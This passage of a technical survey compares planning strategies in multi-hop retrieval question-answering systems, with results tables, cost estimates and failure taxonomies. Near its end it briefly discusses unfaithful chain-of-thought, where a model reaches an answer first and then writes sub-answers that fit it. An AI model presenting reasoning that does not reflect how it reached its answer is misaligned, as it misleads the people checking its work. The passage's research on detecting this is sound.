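Line 4 can add details from a passage to the next sub-question as well as fill in a placeholder. In one example, a mine in Madagascar is rich in an element first discovered in 1791, and the question is which US holiday falls on the discoverer's birthday. D²Plan's first answer was "titanium". Simple substitution would have produced a question about the person who discovered titanium, but the Reasoner also added the name William Gregor from the passage. It then found that Gregor was born on 25 December and answered Christmas. Search-R1, which doesn't plan, also found Gregor's name, but then searched for "person born on Thanksgiving" and answered Thanksgiving.

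Line 5 helped with a question about which chemical element sounds like a synonym for a dog-walking tool. The plan's first step was to find a tool used in dog walking, but the search returned pages about engineering tools called dogs. The second query was worse because it named those engineering tools. The Reasoner then merged the first two sub-questions into one about a synonym for the tool, and searched for a synonym of "leash or harness". The search returned a passage in which a leash is also called a lead, and the system answered lead.

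The word "leash" came from the model, not from any passage, so the model already had the information to answer the sub-question it had failed on. The lookup in the original plan was unnecessary.

D²Plan revises its plan only when its searches find nothing relevant. On the Antiochus question, the Purifier would probably treat the passage about Cleopatra IV as relevant, so D²Plan would leave the doubt about the mother unexamined, just as a fixed plan would.

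### How much does revision add?

Luo, Wu and Feng trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with no plan, a fixed plan or a revisable plan. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, after supervised fine-tuning alone and with RL added.

| Training | Plan | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 41.40 | 22.37 | 18.45 | 27.41 |
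| SFT | Fixed | 46.40 | 23.42 | 21.24 | 30.35 |
| SFT | Revisable | 48.64 | 26.23 | 25.00 | 33.29 |
| SFT and RL | None | 49.98 | 28.13 | 21.84 | 33.32 |
| SFT and RL | Fixed | 50.37 | 29.38 | 23.30 | 34.35 |
| SFT and RL | Revisable | 52.53 | 33.14 | 25.97 | 37.21 |

Before RL, the fixed plan added 2.9 points, and making it revisable added another 2.9. After RL, the fixed plan added only 1.0 point on average, but revision still added 2.9. RL therefore seems to have given the agent without a plan most of the benefit of a fixed plan, but not the benefit of revision. The differences on FRAMES are small in absolute terms. After RL, the fixed plan added 12 correct answers and revision added 22.

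Revision may not explain all of the gain from the last step, because the fixed-plan version also couldn't repeat a failed search. The next table shows the number of searches on MuSiQue for the versions without RL. A search counts as useful if its results contained the answer to at least one annotated sub-question.

| Plan | Searches per question | Useful searches | Share useful | Different sub-answers found |
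|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 1.26 | 55% | 1.11 |
| Fixed | 2.65 | 1.57 | 59% | 1.22 |
| Revisable | 4.45 | 2.48 | 56% | 1.44 |

The revisable version found more because it searched nearly twice as often as the version with no plan. Its searches were no more likely to be useful. The fixed-plan version found 0.30 new sub-answers per extra search, while the revisable version found 0.12 for each search it made beyond the fixed-plan version's total. Some decline is natural, since later searches look for facts that earlier ones missed. But an agent without a plan might also improve if it were trained to retry failed searches, and the experiment did not test such an agent.

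Revising the plan often comes too late to produce a correct answer. When D²Plan revised its plan on MuSiQue, the next search was useful 47% of the time, but only 18% of the final answers were correct. These were hard questions on which several searches had already failed. Without the rewards for adapting the plan, the figures were 45% and 14%.

### How does D²Plan avoid unnecessary sub-questions?

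During RL, the Reasoner gets a small reward if its plan has as many sub-questions as the annotated number of hops, or if it leaves a single-hop question whole. Without this reward, it sometimes added redundant sub-questions, such as "Who is Ulrich Walter?" when asked where Ulrich Walter's employer has its headquarters. Gemini 3 Flash flagged redundant sub-questions in a sample of 600 questions, and people checked the results. There were 25 cases without the reward and 5 with it.

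Removing the reward also lowered accuracy on MuSiQue from 33.1% to 30.5%. The 20 additional cases are only 3.3% of the sample, so they could explain that drop only if nearly all of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. The reward probably improved the plans in other ways too.

The reward didn't make the number of sub-questions more accurate on four-hop questions. The model wrote 3.20 sub-questions on average with the reward and 3.45 without it, but answered slightly more questions correctly with the reward. Some of the annotated hops may have been unnecessary, like the step from Belfast to Northern Ireland in the question about Billy Giles.

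### Can a system rewrite its plan after it has finished?

In *ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the system revises its plan only after it has answered the whole question and found that the evidence doesn't support the answer. A language model then reads the complete record, looks for the mistake and writes advice on how to split the question better. The system starts again with a new plan, up to three times.

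With GPT-4o-mini on 200 MuSiQue questions, this raised accuracy from 37.5% with no second attempt to 41.5% with up to three, a gain of eight questions. The system got more attempts as well as better plans, and Wu and colleagues don't report a version that ran again without the advice. Starting again also repeats work, whereas D²Plan keeps the sub-answers it has already found.

### What if a system splits a question only when a search fails?

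D²Plan decides whether to plan before it has searched. In August 2026, Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, proposed searching first. Their system needs no training and works like this:

1. Search for the whole question and ask a language model to answer it from the top five passages.
2. If the model finds an answer there, stop.
3. If not, split the question in two, with the part that has to come first in front. A second prompt checks that the two parts together still ask the original question, and may repair them once.
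4. Treat the first part as a new question and return to line 1.
5. Rewrite the second part using what the first one found, and treat it in the same way.
6. Combine the two answers.

One example question is when the battle of the birthplace of the performer of *III* began. If five passages aren't enough to answer it, Hi-Q might first look for the performer's birthplace. It splits that question further only if another search fails. Once it identifies the performer as Stanton Moore, it uses his name to search for his birthplace. The plan therefore grows two lines at a time, and only where a search has failed.

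Whether to split depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the passages can't answer the question, R the cost of splitting a question that they could have answered, and U the cost of not splitting one that they couldn't. Splitting is the better choice when p × U is at least (1 − p) × R, or

p ≥ R / (R + U)

The paper's results allow a rough estimate of this threshold. With GPT-4o-mini, Hi-Q split about 35% of questions across HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Splitting every question lowered exact match by 3.4 points. If that loss fell on the 65% that didn't need splitting, every 100 unnecessary splits lost about 5 correct answers. Searching only once scored 9.7 points below Hi-Q, or about 28 fewer correct answers for every 100 questions that needed splitting. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 28), or about 15%, so splitting is worthwhile even if the passages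 are probably good enough.

This estimate leaves out the cost of the extra model calls. It also depends on a small test, where the 3.4-point loss was about 10 questions out of 300.

Hi-Q splits a question whenever the model fails to find an answer in the passages, rather than calculating a probability. That signal is fairly reliable. The model failed to answer 11 of 100 ordinary questions, and it answered only 1 of 50 questions that the researchers had altered to make them unanswerable. Using a trained classifier instead to decide whether to split the original question didn't improve accuracy, and it raised model calls from 7.6 per question to between 8.6 and 10.4.

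Writing the whole decomposition at once lowered Hi-Q's average exact match from 57.9% to 51.5%. Part of this drop probably comes from splitting questions unnecessarily, so not all of it is evidence for revisable plans. On HotpotQA, the single-step version lost 6.3 points, although Hi-Q split only 10.7% of the questions. If the whole loss came from those questions, the single-step version would have had to lose the correct answer on more than half of them.

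Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, also found an advantage in retrieving a passage before splitting the question. The experiment used sub-questions to check whether a passage contained the evidence for a later hop. It measured AUC, the probability that a relevant passage scores higher than an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. The original question scored 0.546. Sub-questions that Qwen2.5-7B wrote without searching scored 0.533, and those it wrote after seeing the top retrieved paragraph scored 0.637. Correct human sub-questions scored 0.840, so seeing one paragraph closed about a third of the gap between sub-questions written without searching and correct human ones. These scores measure how well the sub-questions check evidence and don't show how many more questions a system would answer.

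### Does a system need to write a plan at all?

A system that rewrote its whole plan after every answer would be searching step by step. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) takes that approach. The system writes one sub-question, answers it, adds both to a table, and writes the next sub-question from the original question and the table. The passages don't stay in the context, and every sub-question names the things it asks about.

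In October 2026 they compared it with Hi-Q and with LogicRAG, which plans its sub-questions in advance. All three used the same language model to answer 1,000 MuSiQue questions.

| Language model | LogicRAG | Hi-Q | DeFT-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 52.9% | 58.3% | 63.6% |

DeFT-RAG used a second model, with 4 billion parameters, to select the relevant passages and decide when to stop. Kang and Li had fine-tuned this model on the benchmarks' training questions. On 300 of the MuSiQue questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the fine-tuned model and 58.7% with the original model, so training on the benchmark may account for much of the lead over Hi-Q. Even so, a good step-by-step system can match one that revises its plan.

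### Can a system recover from a bad first step?

An early mistake may do less harm in search than in the puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé studied, where a model that left out a piece could never get it back. Kim and colleagues tested this by having Hi-Q split each question in several different ways, answer it using each split, and vote on the final answer. If a bad first split often ruined the result, voting should have helped a lot. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, exact match rose only from 37.4% with one split to 38.3% with two and 39.0% with three, while the cost rose to 2.6 times the original.

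The Hi-Q paper concludes that early splitting errors rarely reach the final answer. That may be right for Hi-Q, but the evidence is indirect. The same model can make the same mistake in all three splits, and voting can reject the only correct run. After voting, 61% of the answers still didn't match the reference. The percentage of questions that at least one of the three runs answered correctly would be more informative.

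Hi-Q can recover when a bad sub-question has no answer in the passages, because the failed search leads to another split. But some bad sub-questions do have answers, as in Kang and Li's example of a question about who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. LogicRAG searched for the composer's label instead, found one, and named the wrong owner. Every search had succeeded, so a system that revises its plan only after failed searches would not have changed it.

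### Can a router tell which questions need a plan?

A router is a program that chooses a method for each question. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential router that chooses whether the language model should answer from memory, after one search, or after several. To make training examples, the researchers ran all three methods and labelled each question with the simplest one that answered it correctly. If all three failed, the label depended on whether the question came from a single-hop or multi-hop benchmark.

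The router agreed with the labels 54.5% of the time. The table shows where it sent each kind of question.

| Simplest suitable method | Sent to memory | Sent to one search | Sent to several searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| One search | 10% | 66% | 23% |
| Several searches | 3% | 31% | 65% |

Using several searches for a simple question mainly wastes time, while using only one for a multi-hop question makes the answer less accurate. Answering took about 3 seconds with one search and 27 with several, so the unnecessary searches added about 24 seconds. With FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022, using several searches lowered exact match on three single-hop benchmarks by 0.8 points on average. On three multi-hop benchmarks, using only one search lowered it by 9.1 points.

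Across all six benchmarks, the router scored 37.2%, compared with 34.8% for searching once on every question and 39.0% for using the longer method on every question. It took 41% as long as the longer method. A perfect router would have scored 45.0%, because some questions went wrong only when the model searched more. That figure is a little high, since a perfect router also benefits whenever one of the three methods is right by luck.

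FLAN-T5-XL is obsolete, but routers have not clearly improved. Kim and colleagues retrained the Adaptive-RAG router on MuSiQue questions and used Qwen3.6-27B to answer them. The router chose several searches for 959 of 1,000 questions and scored 26.4%, while using several searches for every question scored 27.3%. This was a harsh test because every MuSiQue question is meant to be multi-hop, so a router has little to gain by treating some differently.

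Commercial routers have a similar problem when they choose between language models. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) compared them with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. At the same cost, the random choice did significantly better than every commercial router except one, which the researchers had fitted to their own training data. None of the commercial routers was much more likely to send a hard question to a more capable model. Choosing a model differs from choosing a search method, but both require estimating how hard a question is.

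The wording of a question can help a system decide how to plan. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) describes DER-RAG, which asks a language model whether a question is a comparison. If it is, such as one between Monet and Pissarro, the system writes all the sub-questions at once. Otherwise, it works through the sub-questions in sequence. *Reasoning in Trees* (2026) adds a third option, leaving the question whole.

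You can't tell from a question's wording whether one search will find the answer. The same question may need splitting with one document collection but not with another that has a page covering every hop. A router that uses the results of a first search has much more information. DeFT-RAG's decision model estimates whether the first ten passages contain all the evidence, and its AUC was 0.933 on MuSiQue and above 0.99 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. It was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, so it would probably do worse on users' questions.

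DeFT-RAG answers immediately only if that estimate is at least 70%. Kang and Li set this threshold high because a multi-hop question will probably get a wrong answer from a single search, while a simple question can still get the right one from the longer process.

Skipping the plan can save tokens without reducing accuracy. ComposeRAG first tries to answer with one search and splits the question only if that answer fails its check. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this cut average token use from 1,219 to 832, and three more answers were correct. The saving would probably be smaller on a benchmark with fewer one-hop questions.

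### When should the searching stop?

A system with a fixed plan stops after the last sub-question. Other systems need a rule for when to stop, and a limit in case the rule never applies.

| System | Stops when | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER-RAG | It has written as many sub-questions as it predicted | The predicted number | It answers |
| D²Plan | Every sub-question in the current plan has an answer | Three searches per sub-question and one revision | It answers the sub-question without evidence |
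| Hi-Q | The passages answer the current question | Four levels of splitting | That branch ends without an answer |
| DeFT-RAG | The decision model judges that the sub-answers are enough | Six sub-questions | It tries the whole question again with up to 20 passages |

DER-RAG predicts the number of steps from the question alone, so it can't add a step if a search turns up something unexpected. DeFT-RAG decides whether to continue after each answer. Its decision model was less accurate at this than at judging the first search, with an AUC of 0.904 on MuSiQue and 0.845 on HotpotQA. Stopping a hop too early usually gives a wrong answer, while an extra sub-question mostly adds time.

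These rules also treat a sub-question as either answered or unanswered. On the Antiochus question, DeFT-RAG's table would look complete because it would contain Cleopatra IV and Ptolemy VIII. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Hi-Q's signal can't represent partial or conflicting evidence.

No rule for when to continue can help if the fact isn't in the collection. One question asks how far the baseball player Hod Lisenbee's place of death is from Nashville. D²Plan found that he died in Clarksville, Tennessee, and then searched for the distance. The distance is 45 miles in the Wikipedia article, but the number was missing from the collection's copy. D²Plan reworded its query, failed again and answered 95 miles. A user would have been better off learning that the system couldn't find the distance, although both responses score zero on exact match.

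### How much does one more correct answer cost?

The cost of each additional correct answer is the extra cost per question divided by the gain in accuracy. Kim and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate this for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over three benchmarks. Their cheaper version of Hi-Q splits only the original question and writes shorter explanations.

| System | Exact match | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
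|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 44.2% | 2.92 | 43,701 | 74 | 6.4 |
| Hi-Q, cheaper version | 54.6% | 2.93 | 4,641 | 131 | 4.8 |
| Hi-Q, full version | 57.9% | 5.70 | 12,343 | 558 | 13.5 |

Moving from the cheaper version to the full one adds 2.77 model calls per question and 3.3 correct answers per 100 questions. Each additional correct answer takes about 84 extra calls (2.77 / 0.033), along with about 233,000 extra input tokens, 13,000 extra output tokens and 4.4 minutes of extra waiting, all spread over 30 questions. At the August 2026 prices the paper quotes, the extra tokens cost about 4 cents.

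For most purposes 4 cents is a good price for a correct answer, and the delay may matter more. The delay varies between questions, because Hi-Q doesn't split those it can answer with its first search.

Voting is worse value. Voting with three first splits takes 1.6 extra runs per question and yields 1.6 more correct answers per 100 questions, so each additional correct answer takes 100 extra runs. At Hi-Q's average cost per question, those 100 runs cost about 22 cents.

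In the D²Plan versions without RL, the fixed plan needed about 35 extra searches on MuSiQue for each additional correct answer. Making the plan revisable produced more correct answers, but each of these needed 64 extra searches. A designer who has to limit searches might therefore choose the fixed plan even though the revisable one is more accurate.

Higher accuracy doesn't always require more computation. The lighter version of Hi-Q was faster than IRCoT and scored 10.4 points higher with about a tenth of the input tokens. Designers can also save sub-answers for later questions. When DeFT-RAG did this across 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it reused an earlier answer for 23% of its sub-questions and made 13% fewer calls to the main language model, with no loss of accuracy. Unrelated questions from real users would probably overlap less than MuSiQue's.

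## What new ways of failing does a plan introduce?

A system that writes its sub-questions in advance can misjudge how many lookups the question needs or which must come first. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, lists three mistakes in splitting a task: omitting a sub-goal, adding a needless one, and putting sub-goals in the wrong order. Published plans and runs contain at least five other kinds of failure. The table sorts all eight by the stage at which they arise.

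| Stage | Failure | Example | Sign in the record of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Wrong reading | The singer of "Wrecking Ball" has a spouse. How many stars does the flag of the spouse's country have? The plan starts with a search for another song from about the same time | A sub-question about something the user didn't mention |
| Writing the plan | Missing hop | Who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme? No line looks for the guitarist | A clue in the question that no sub-question uses |
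| Writing the plan | Superfluous hop | Which city did Nicolae Ceaușescu's wife move to after elementary school? The fourth line repeats the second | Two sub-questions with the same answer |
| Writing the plan | Wrong order | Which Greyhound bus station serves the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed a band? The system looks for the city before it knows the performer | A query with "the performer" in place of a name |
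| Writing the plan | Unanswerable sub-question | Which pizza chain has locations in more cities, Round Table Pizza or Marion's Piazza? The plan needs the number of cities for each | Repeated failed searches, or a figure that no passage contains |
| Writing the plan | Lost constraint | Which animal races for a national title as part of a post-season college football game? The first sub-question is only about the game | Several answers that fit the sub-question equally well |
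| Writing the plan | Guess stated as fact | On which continent is the country where Motumua is? The plan treats Motumua as a country | A claim in a sub-question that has no source |
| Carrying out the plan | Poor execution | What do Jessica's bracelets cost, at $2 for each letter of her name? The plan is right, but the person following it counts six letters | A sound sub-question with a wrong answer beside it |

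The examples of the song, the Romanian city and the bracelets come from plans that *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested on people and on an agent. The guitarist and the buses come from Kang and Li. The pizza chains and the racing animal come from the 2019 DecompRC paper by Min and colleagues, and Motumua comes from a run of APEX-Searcher.

### What reduces these failures?

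A system can guard against misreading a question by trying several readings before choosing one. DecompRC splits each question as a chain, as two conditions on the same thing, and as a comparison, and it also tries the question whole. A scoring model then picks the best version after seeing the answers and evidence each one produced. This method scored 70.6 F1 on HotpotQA, compared with 63.6 when the split was chosen from the question alone. Perfect choices would have scored 76.8, so choosing after seeing the answers and evidence closed about half the gap.

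Splitting can also prevent misreadings. Min and colleagues reversed 665 comparison questions, for example by changing "born earlier" to "born later", and kept the lower of each model's two scores on each pair. DecompRC, which splits questions, averaged 55.8 F1, compared with 19.3 for a similar model that read each question whole. DecompRC looks up the same two dates for both versions and leaves the comparison to a fixed rule, so one changed word is less likely to cause an error.

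Training can discourage missing and superfluous hops. In GlobalRAG, Luo and colleagues treat a plan as a graph of sub-questions with links between them, and reward the planner for matching a reference graph:

R = exp(−d / (N + E))

Here d is the number of edits needed to turn the planner's graph into the reference graph, which has N sub-questions and E links. The Antiochus plan has two sub-questions and one link. If the planner leaves out one sub-question, it also loses the link, so d is 2 and the reward is exp(−2/3), or 0.51. Adding a needless third sub-question that depends on the second gives the same reward. If the planner writes both sub-questions but doesn't link them, d is 1 and the reward is 0.72. Removing this reward lowered GlobalRAG's accuracy only slightly. D²Plan uses a simpler reward for writing the right number of sub-questions, which made redundant ones much rarer.

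A plan can lead a system to search with a phrase it hasn't yet resolved. One question about buses required identifying the performer of the album *Darlings* and then the city where his band formed. The performer is Kevin Drew, his band formed in Toronto, and the answer is the Toronto Coach Terminal. LogicRAG, a plan-first system running on GPT-4o-mini, searched for the city where "the performer" formed, got passages about bands from other cities, and never looked up the performer. Kang and Li's own system avoids this by writing each sub-question only when it can name everything in it. A plan-first program could probably catch many such cases by checking each query for unresolved phrases before sending it.

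The pizza question is harder to repair because its plan looks sensible. The passages describe Round Table Pizza as a large chain in the western United States and say that Marion's Piazza has nine restaurants around Dayton, Ohio. A reader can infer that Round Table is in more cities, but no passage gives a number for the executor to record. A system that can revise its plan or return to the whole question could still answer it.

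If a plan drops one of the question's constraints, the mistake can go unnoticed because every search may still succeed. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls this "Restriction Neglect" and gives the example of an agent that ignores the words "full-time" when it plans a job search. Min and colleagues suggest giving the executor the original question along with each sub-question. In the racing animal example, the executor could then use the original question to work out which of the many post-season games to look for.

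A wrong guess is sometimes harmless, as in the Motumua run, where the executor's search made up for it. Reading a passage before writing the plan should prevent some guesses, and Kumar found that doing so made sub-questions more useful for checking evidence.

A good plan can still fail when the model carries it out. Kang and Li describe systems that fail to replace a placeholder once they have the answer, or that replace it with the wrong name. An agent can also write a plan and then not follow it. Reading errors are another common cause of failure, and irrelevant passages make them more likely. On 92 MuSiQue questions that needed only one search, giving GPT-4o-mini ten passages instead of five raised the share of questions with all the necessary evidence from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. Removing the irrelevant passages from the ten raised accuracy to 79%. This step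 used the benchmark's labels to identify irrelevant passages, so a filter without those labels would help less.

### How many failures come from the plan itself?

In an early experiment with people, Min and colleagues (2019) took 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA that annotators had split into sub-questions. Other people answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question or combining information from different paragraphs. They scored 72.7 F1, and the researchers examined 15 failures.

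| Reason for the failure | Number | Did the decomposition cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The first sub-question had several possible answers | 3 | Yes |
| The sub-questions left out information | 2 | Yes |
| A sub-question needed more than one paragraph | 2 | Yes |
| The answer only partly matched the reference | 3 | No |
| The person made a mistake | 3 | No |
| The reference answer was wrong | 1 | No |
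| The question was confusing | 1 | No |

The decomposition caused seven of the 15 failures (47%), which is 14% of all the questions, even though people chose the splits and people did the reading. The test is now mainly of historical interest because it was very small and hid the original question, which many later systems use at some point.

Later estimates of how many failures come from planning vary widely. In *PRISM* (2025), 8 of 100 inspected failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue came from the decomposition, for instance because it split the question too finely. *When RAG Meets Query Planning* (2026) attributes 36% of a plan-first system's errors to planning, mostly because the planner missed that one sub-question depended on another. Retrieval caused 32%, and in another 19% the system had the right sub-answers but combined them wrongly. The systems and questions differed, so these shares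 don't show which planner was better.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, report much higher shares for other kinds of task. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks of increasing length and used a language model to label the cause of each of the 1,995 failures. These labels agreed closely with an expert's on a sample of 40 runs.

| Task | Failed runs | Share due to planning errors |
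|---|---|---|
| Using websites | 582 | 74.9% |
| Giving commands to an operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Querying databases | 53 | 79.3% |
| Moving blocks with simulated robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |

Planning errors accounted for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Together, these figures imply an overall share of 57%, which doesn't quite match the 51% implied by the table.

None of the four tasks is multi-hop question answering. Wang and colleagues count single wrong actions, such as a command with a syntax error, as planning errors along with bad plans. The robot tasks are the closest to plan-first search, because the model wrote its whole list of movements before the arms moved. But the model knew where every block was and could choose from only four kinds of action, so it had few ways to fail other than planning badly.

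One of the database failures resembles a missing hop. The agent had to find enrolment, charter schools, test scores, the largest school and the number of high-poverty schools among high schools in Amador County, California. It wrote a single query, which counted the high-poverty schools.

### Do models add needless steps without a plan?

Models can take unnecessary steps without a plan, too. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of six models on questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All six received the passages with each question, so they did no searching, and they received no explicit plans.

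People annotated 1,440 outputs, and the researchers kept 1,080 after removing those for questions whose passages didn't contain the answer. The annotators counted a hop each time a model drew on a new document, compared the total with the number of hops the question needed, and put each output in one of seven categories.

| Number of hops | Category | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | Followed the whole chain |
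| Right | Some wrong | Used a wrong document, name or relation |
| Too few | All correct | Left out a hop but made no other mistake |
| Too few | Some wrong | Left out a hop and got another wrong |
| Too many | Extra hops at the end | Finished the chain and then kept going |
| Too many | Extra hops earlier | Wandered off before or during the chain |
| Any | Question misread | Set out to answer a different question |

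Taking too many hops was the most persistent fault across models and benchmarks, and it was especially common on long chains. On MuSiQue's four-hop questions, the 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen took irrelevant hops before or during the chain 73% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 45% of the time. Early irrelevant hops were more often associated with wrong answers than extra hops at the end, as one would expect, since a model that has finished the chain already has the answer.

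Leaving out a hop was less common but rarely led to a correct answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model did worse on longer chains in general, following the whole chain correctly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions.

An accuracy score counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 answered a very high share of questions correctly, but a much smaller share of its reasoning chains were fully correct. On comparison questions, Claude sometimes skipped a hop and still gave the right answer.

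The annotators separately marked overthinking, which included dwelling on irrelevant details and checking the same fact more than twice. Its rate on MuSiQue ranged from 36.7% for Claude to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yadav and colleagues write that overthinking on 2WikiMultiHopQA almost always led to a wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with their other results on that dataset, where the models overthought between 19% and 41% of the questions but got nearly all of them right. Perhaps the weaker claim is true, that most of the wrong answers involved overthinking.

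Unnecessary steps in a plan may therefore be a failure that also occurs without planning. They can do more harm in a plan, because the executor has to search for an answer to each one and may put a wrong answer in the record. But removing the plan alone would not eliminate unnecessary steps.

### Can anyone tell which plan will help?

If people or models could recognise a bad plan on sight, a system could reject it before searching. Balepur and colleagues tested whether they can, using 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions. Most of the trivia questions were multi-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. Language models wrote two plans for each question without revealing any answers. The 126 participants first chose the plan they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random. They saw its steps one at a time and had a calculator or a web search tool. A ReAct agent running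 on GPT-4o followed the same plans, also one step at a time.

Skilled people can succeed with a poor plan, so the researchers used a formula from educational testing to allow for ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

In this formula, θ is the person's skill, β is the question's difficulty with that plan, and γ controls how sharply the chance of success changes with skill. For example, if γ is 1 and θ is 0, lowering β from 0 to −1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. The researchers fitted a similar formula to the time people took. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β helped more.

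The next table shows how often each method of choosing between two plans picked the more helpful one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model is trained to predict which response people will prefer.

| Who chose the plan | Helped people, maths | Helped people, trivia | Helped the agent, maths | Helped the agent, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
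| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |

With 150 questions of each kind, the people's choices of plan were consistent with chance. They did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. GPT-4o was little better at predicting which plan would help an agent running on GPT-4o. The reward models were worse than chance at predicting which plan would help the agent, so training a planner to maximize their scores could make it less useful.

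Plan length may explain part of this. Plans with fewer steps tended to help both people and the agent on the trivia questions, but the models acting as judges favored plans with more steps. A planner trained on their judgments might learn to split questions into too many steps.

A plan can also be too short. One question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. People preferred a plan to search for this in a single step, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned a page about a cricket competition, the Super Smash. Everyone who used the other plan, which split the search in two, got the answer right. In another case, people preferred a plan to search for the film director Andrew Stanton's "biggest box office hit" over one to search for his "major films". Five of them ended up on the page for *John Carter*, a well-known commercial failure.

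The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans. For both people and the agent, most failures came from making a mistake while carrying out a correct step, such as counting six letters in "Jessica" instead of seven. Checking whether each step is correct would therefore miss many plans that fail in use. Simpler steps might help because they leave less room for mistakes.

### What goes wrong without a plan?

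The best-known failure of step-by-step search is drift. *BOUND* (2026) describes an agent that was researching Albert Einstein, came across the physicist Philipp Lenard in its results, and started researching Lenard instead. An agent can also drift by keeping the right person but dropping a detail from the question, such as the year of an award or the reason for it. Each query looks reasonable given the one before, so the mistake shows only when someone compares the latest query with the original question.

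*DeepPlanner* (2025) describes an agent that drifted after researchers removed its planning stage. The agent ran two names together, began to research an unrelated man called Evan O'Neill Kane, and answered with the wrong birthplace or home town (Darby, Pennsylvania). This single case doesn't show how often a plan prevents drift.

Step-by-step agents can also get stuck or fail to stop. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), based on more than 14 million real search requests, includes a session in which an agent sent six nearly identical queries in a row. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents and found that they often retrieved useful evidence early but tended to keep searching.

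Step-by-step systems can also lose track of facts they have found. On the question about the Greyhound buses, the step-by-step system IRCoT had every passage it needed and wrote that the band was based in Toronto, but it then followed a passage about Philadelphia and answered with that city's bus terminal. The planning system searched in the wrong order on the same question.

This table pairs the risks of the two methods.

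| Task | Risk in step-by-step search | Risk in plan-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the question | Drifting to a related subject | Losing a condition when splitting the question |
| Taking enough steps | Stopping too early | Leaving out a sub-question |
| Avoiding needless steps | Searching after finding the answer | Working through a superfluous sub-question |
| Using what it finds | Losing a fact in a long context | Leaving a placeholder unfilled |
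| Responding to surprises | Following a misleading passage | Keeping to a plan that no longer fits |

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) calls the last planning risk "Rigid Planning Strategy". A revisable plan reduces that risk but gives the system another chance to drift. The remedy in *BOUND* is a short brief that borrows from planning without fixing the searches in advance. It records the original target, its conditions, the confirmed evidence and what is still missing.

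Either kind of search agent could find a correct fact and later replace it with a wrong one. *DeepPlanning* (2026) covers 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 to plan trips and shopping, and in some of them the agent made this mistake, for example by recording a price of ¥100 as ¥150.

No published study seems to count both the failures a plan prevents and the failures it causes for the same model on the same multi-hop questions. Luo and colleagues examined Search-R1, which doesn't plan. They attribute over 94% of the cases where it never found the answer to the lack of a coherent plan or to searches that strayed from their purpose, but they did not count the new failures introduced by GlobalRAG's plans. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses the same error labels for step-by-step agents and full plans. Its label for unfinished work covers both an agent that stops too soon and a plan that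 leaves out part of the task, but the benchmark does not test multi-hop question answering. Otani and colleagues compared the two methods on the same multi-hop questions and found no consistent winner. Planning may therefore have caused about as many failures as it prevented for those models, though accuracy alone can't show which failures it caused and which it prevented.

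## Does a visible plan make mistakes easier to catch?

A plan could still make a system more reliable by making its mistakes easier to find. A bare answer of "Ptolemy VIII" gives a reader little to check. A record that lists Cleopatra IV as the mother and Ptolemy VIII as her father contains two smaller claims, and a person or a program can compare each with the passage behind it. Checking the first claim would show that the word "perhaps" qualifies it in the passage.

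A visible plan makes mistakes easier to catch only if the sub-answers led to the final answer. A model could instead produce the final answer first, by recalling a name from its training, and then write two sub-answers that fit. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) proposes tests that alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

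### What happens when researchers tamper with the reasoning?

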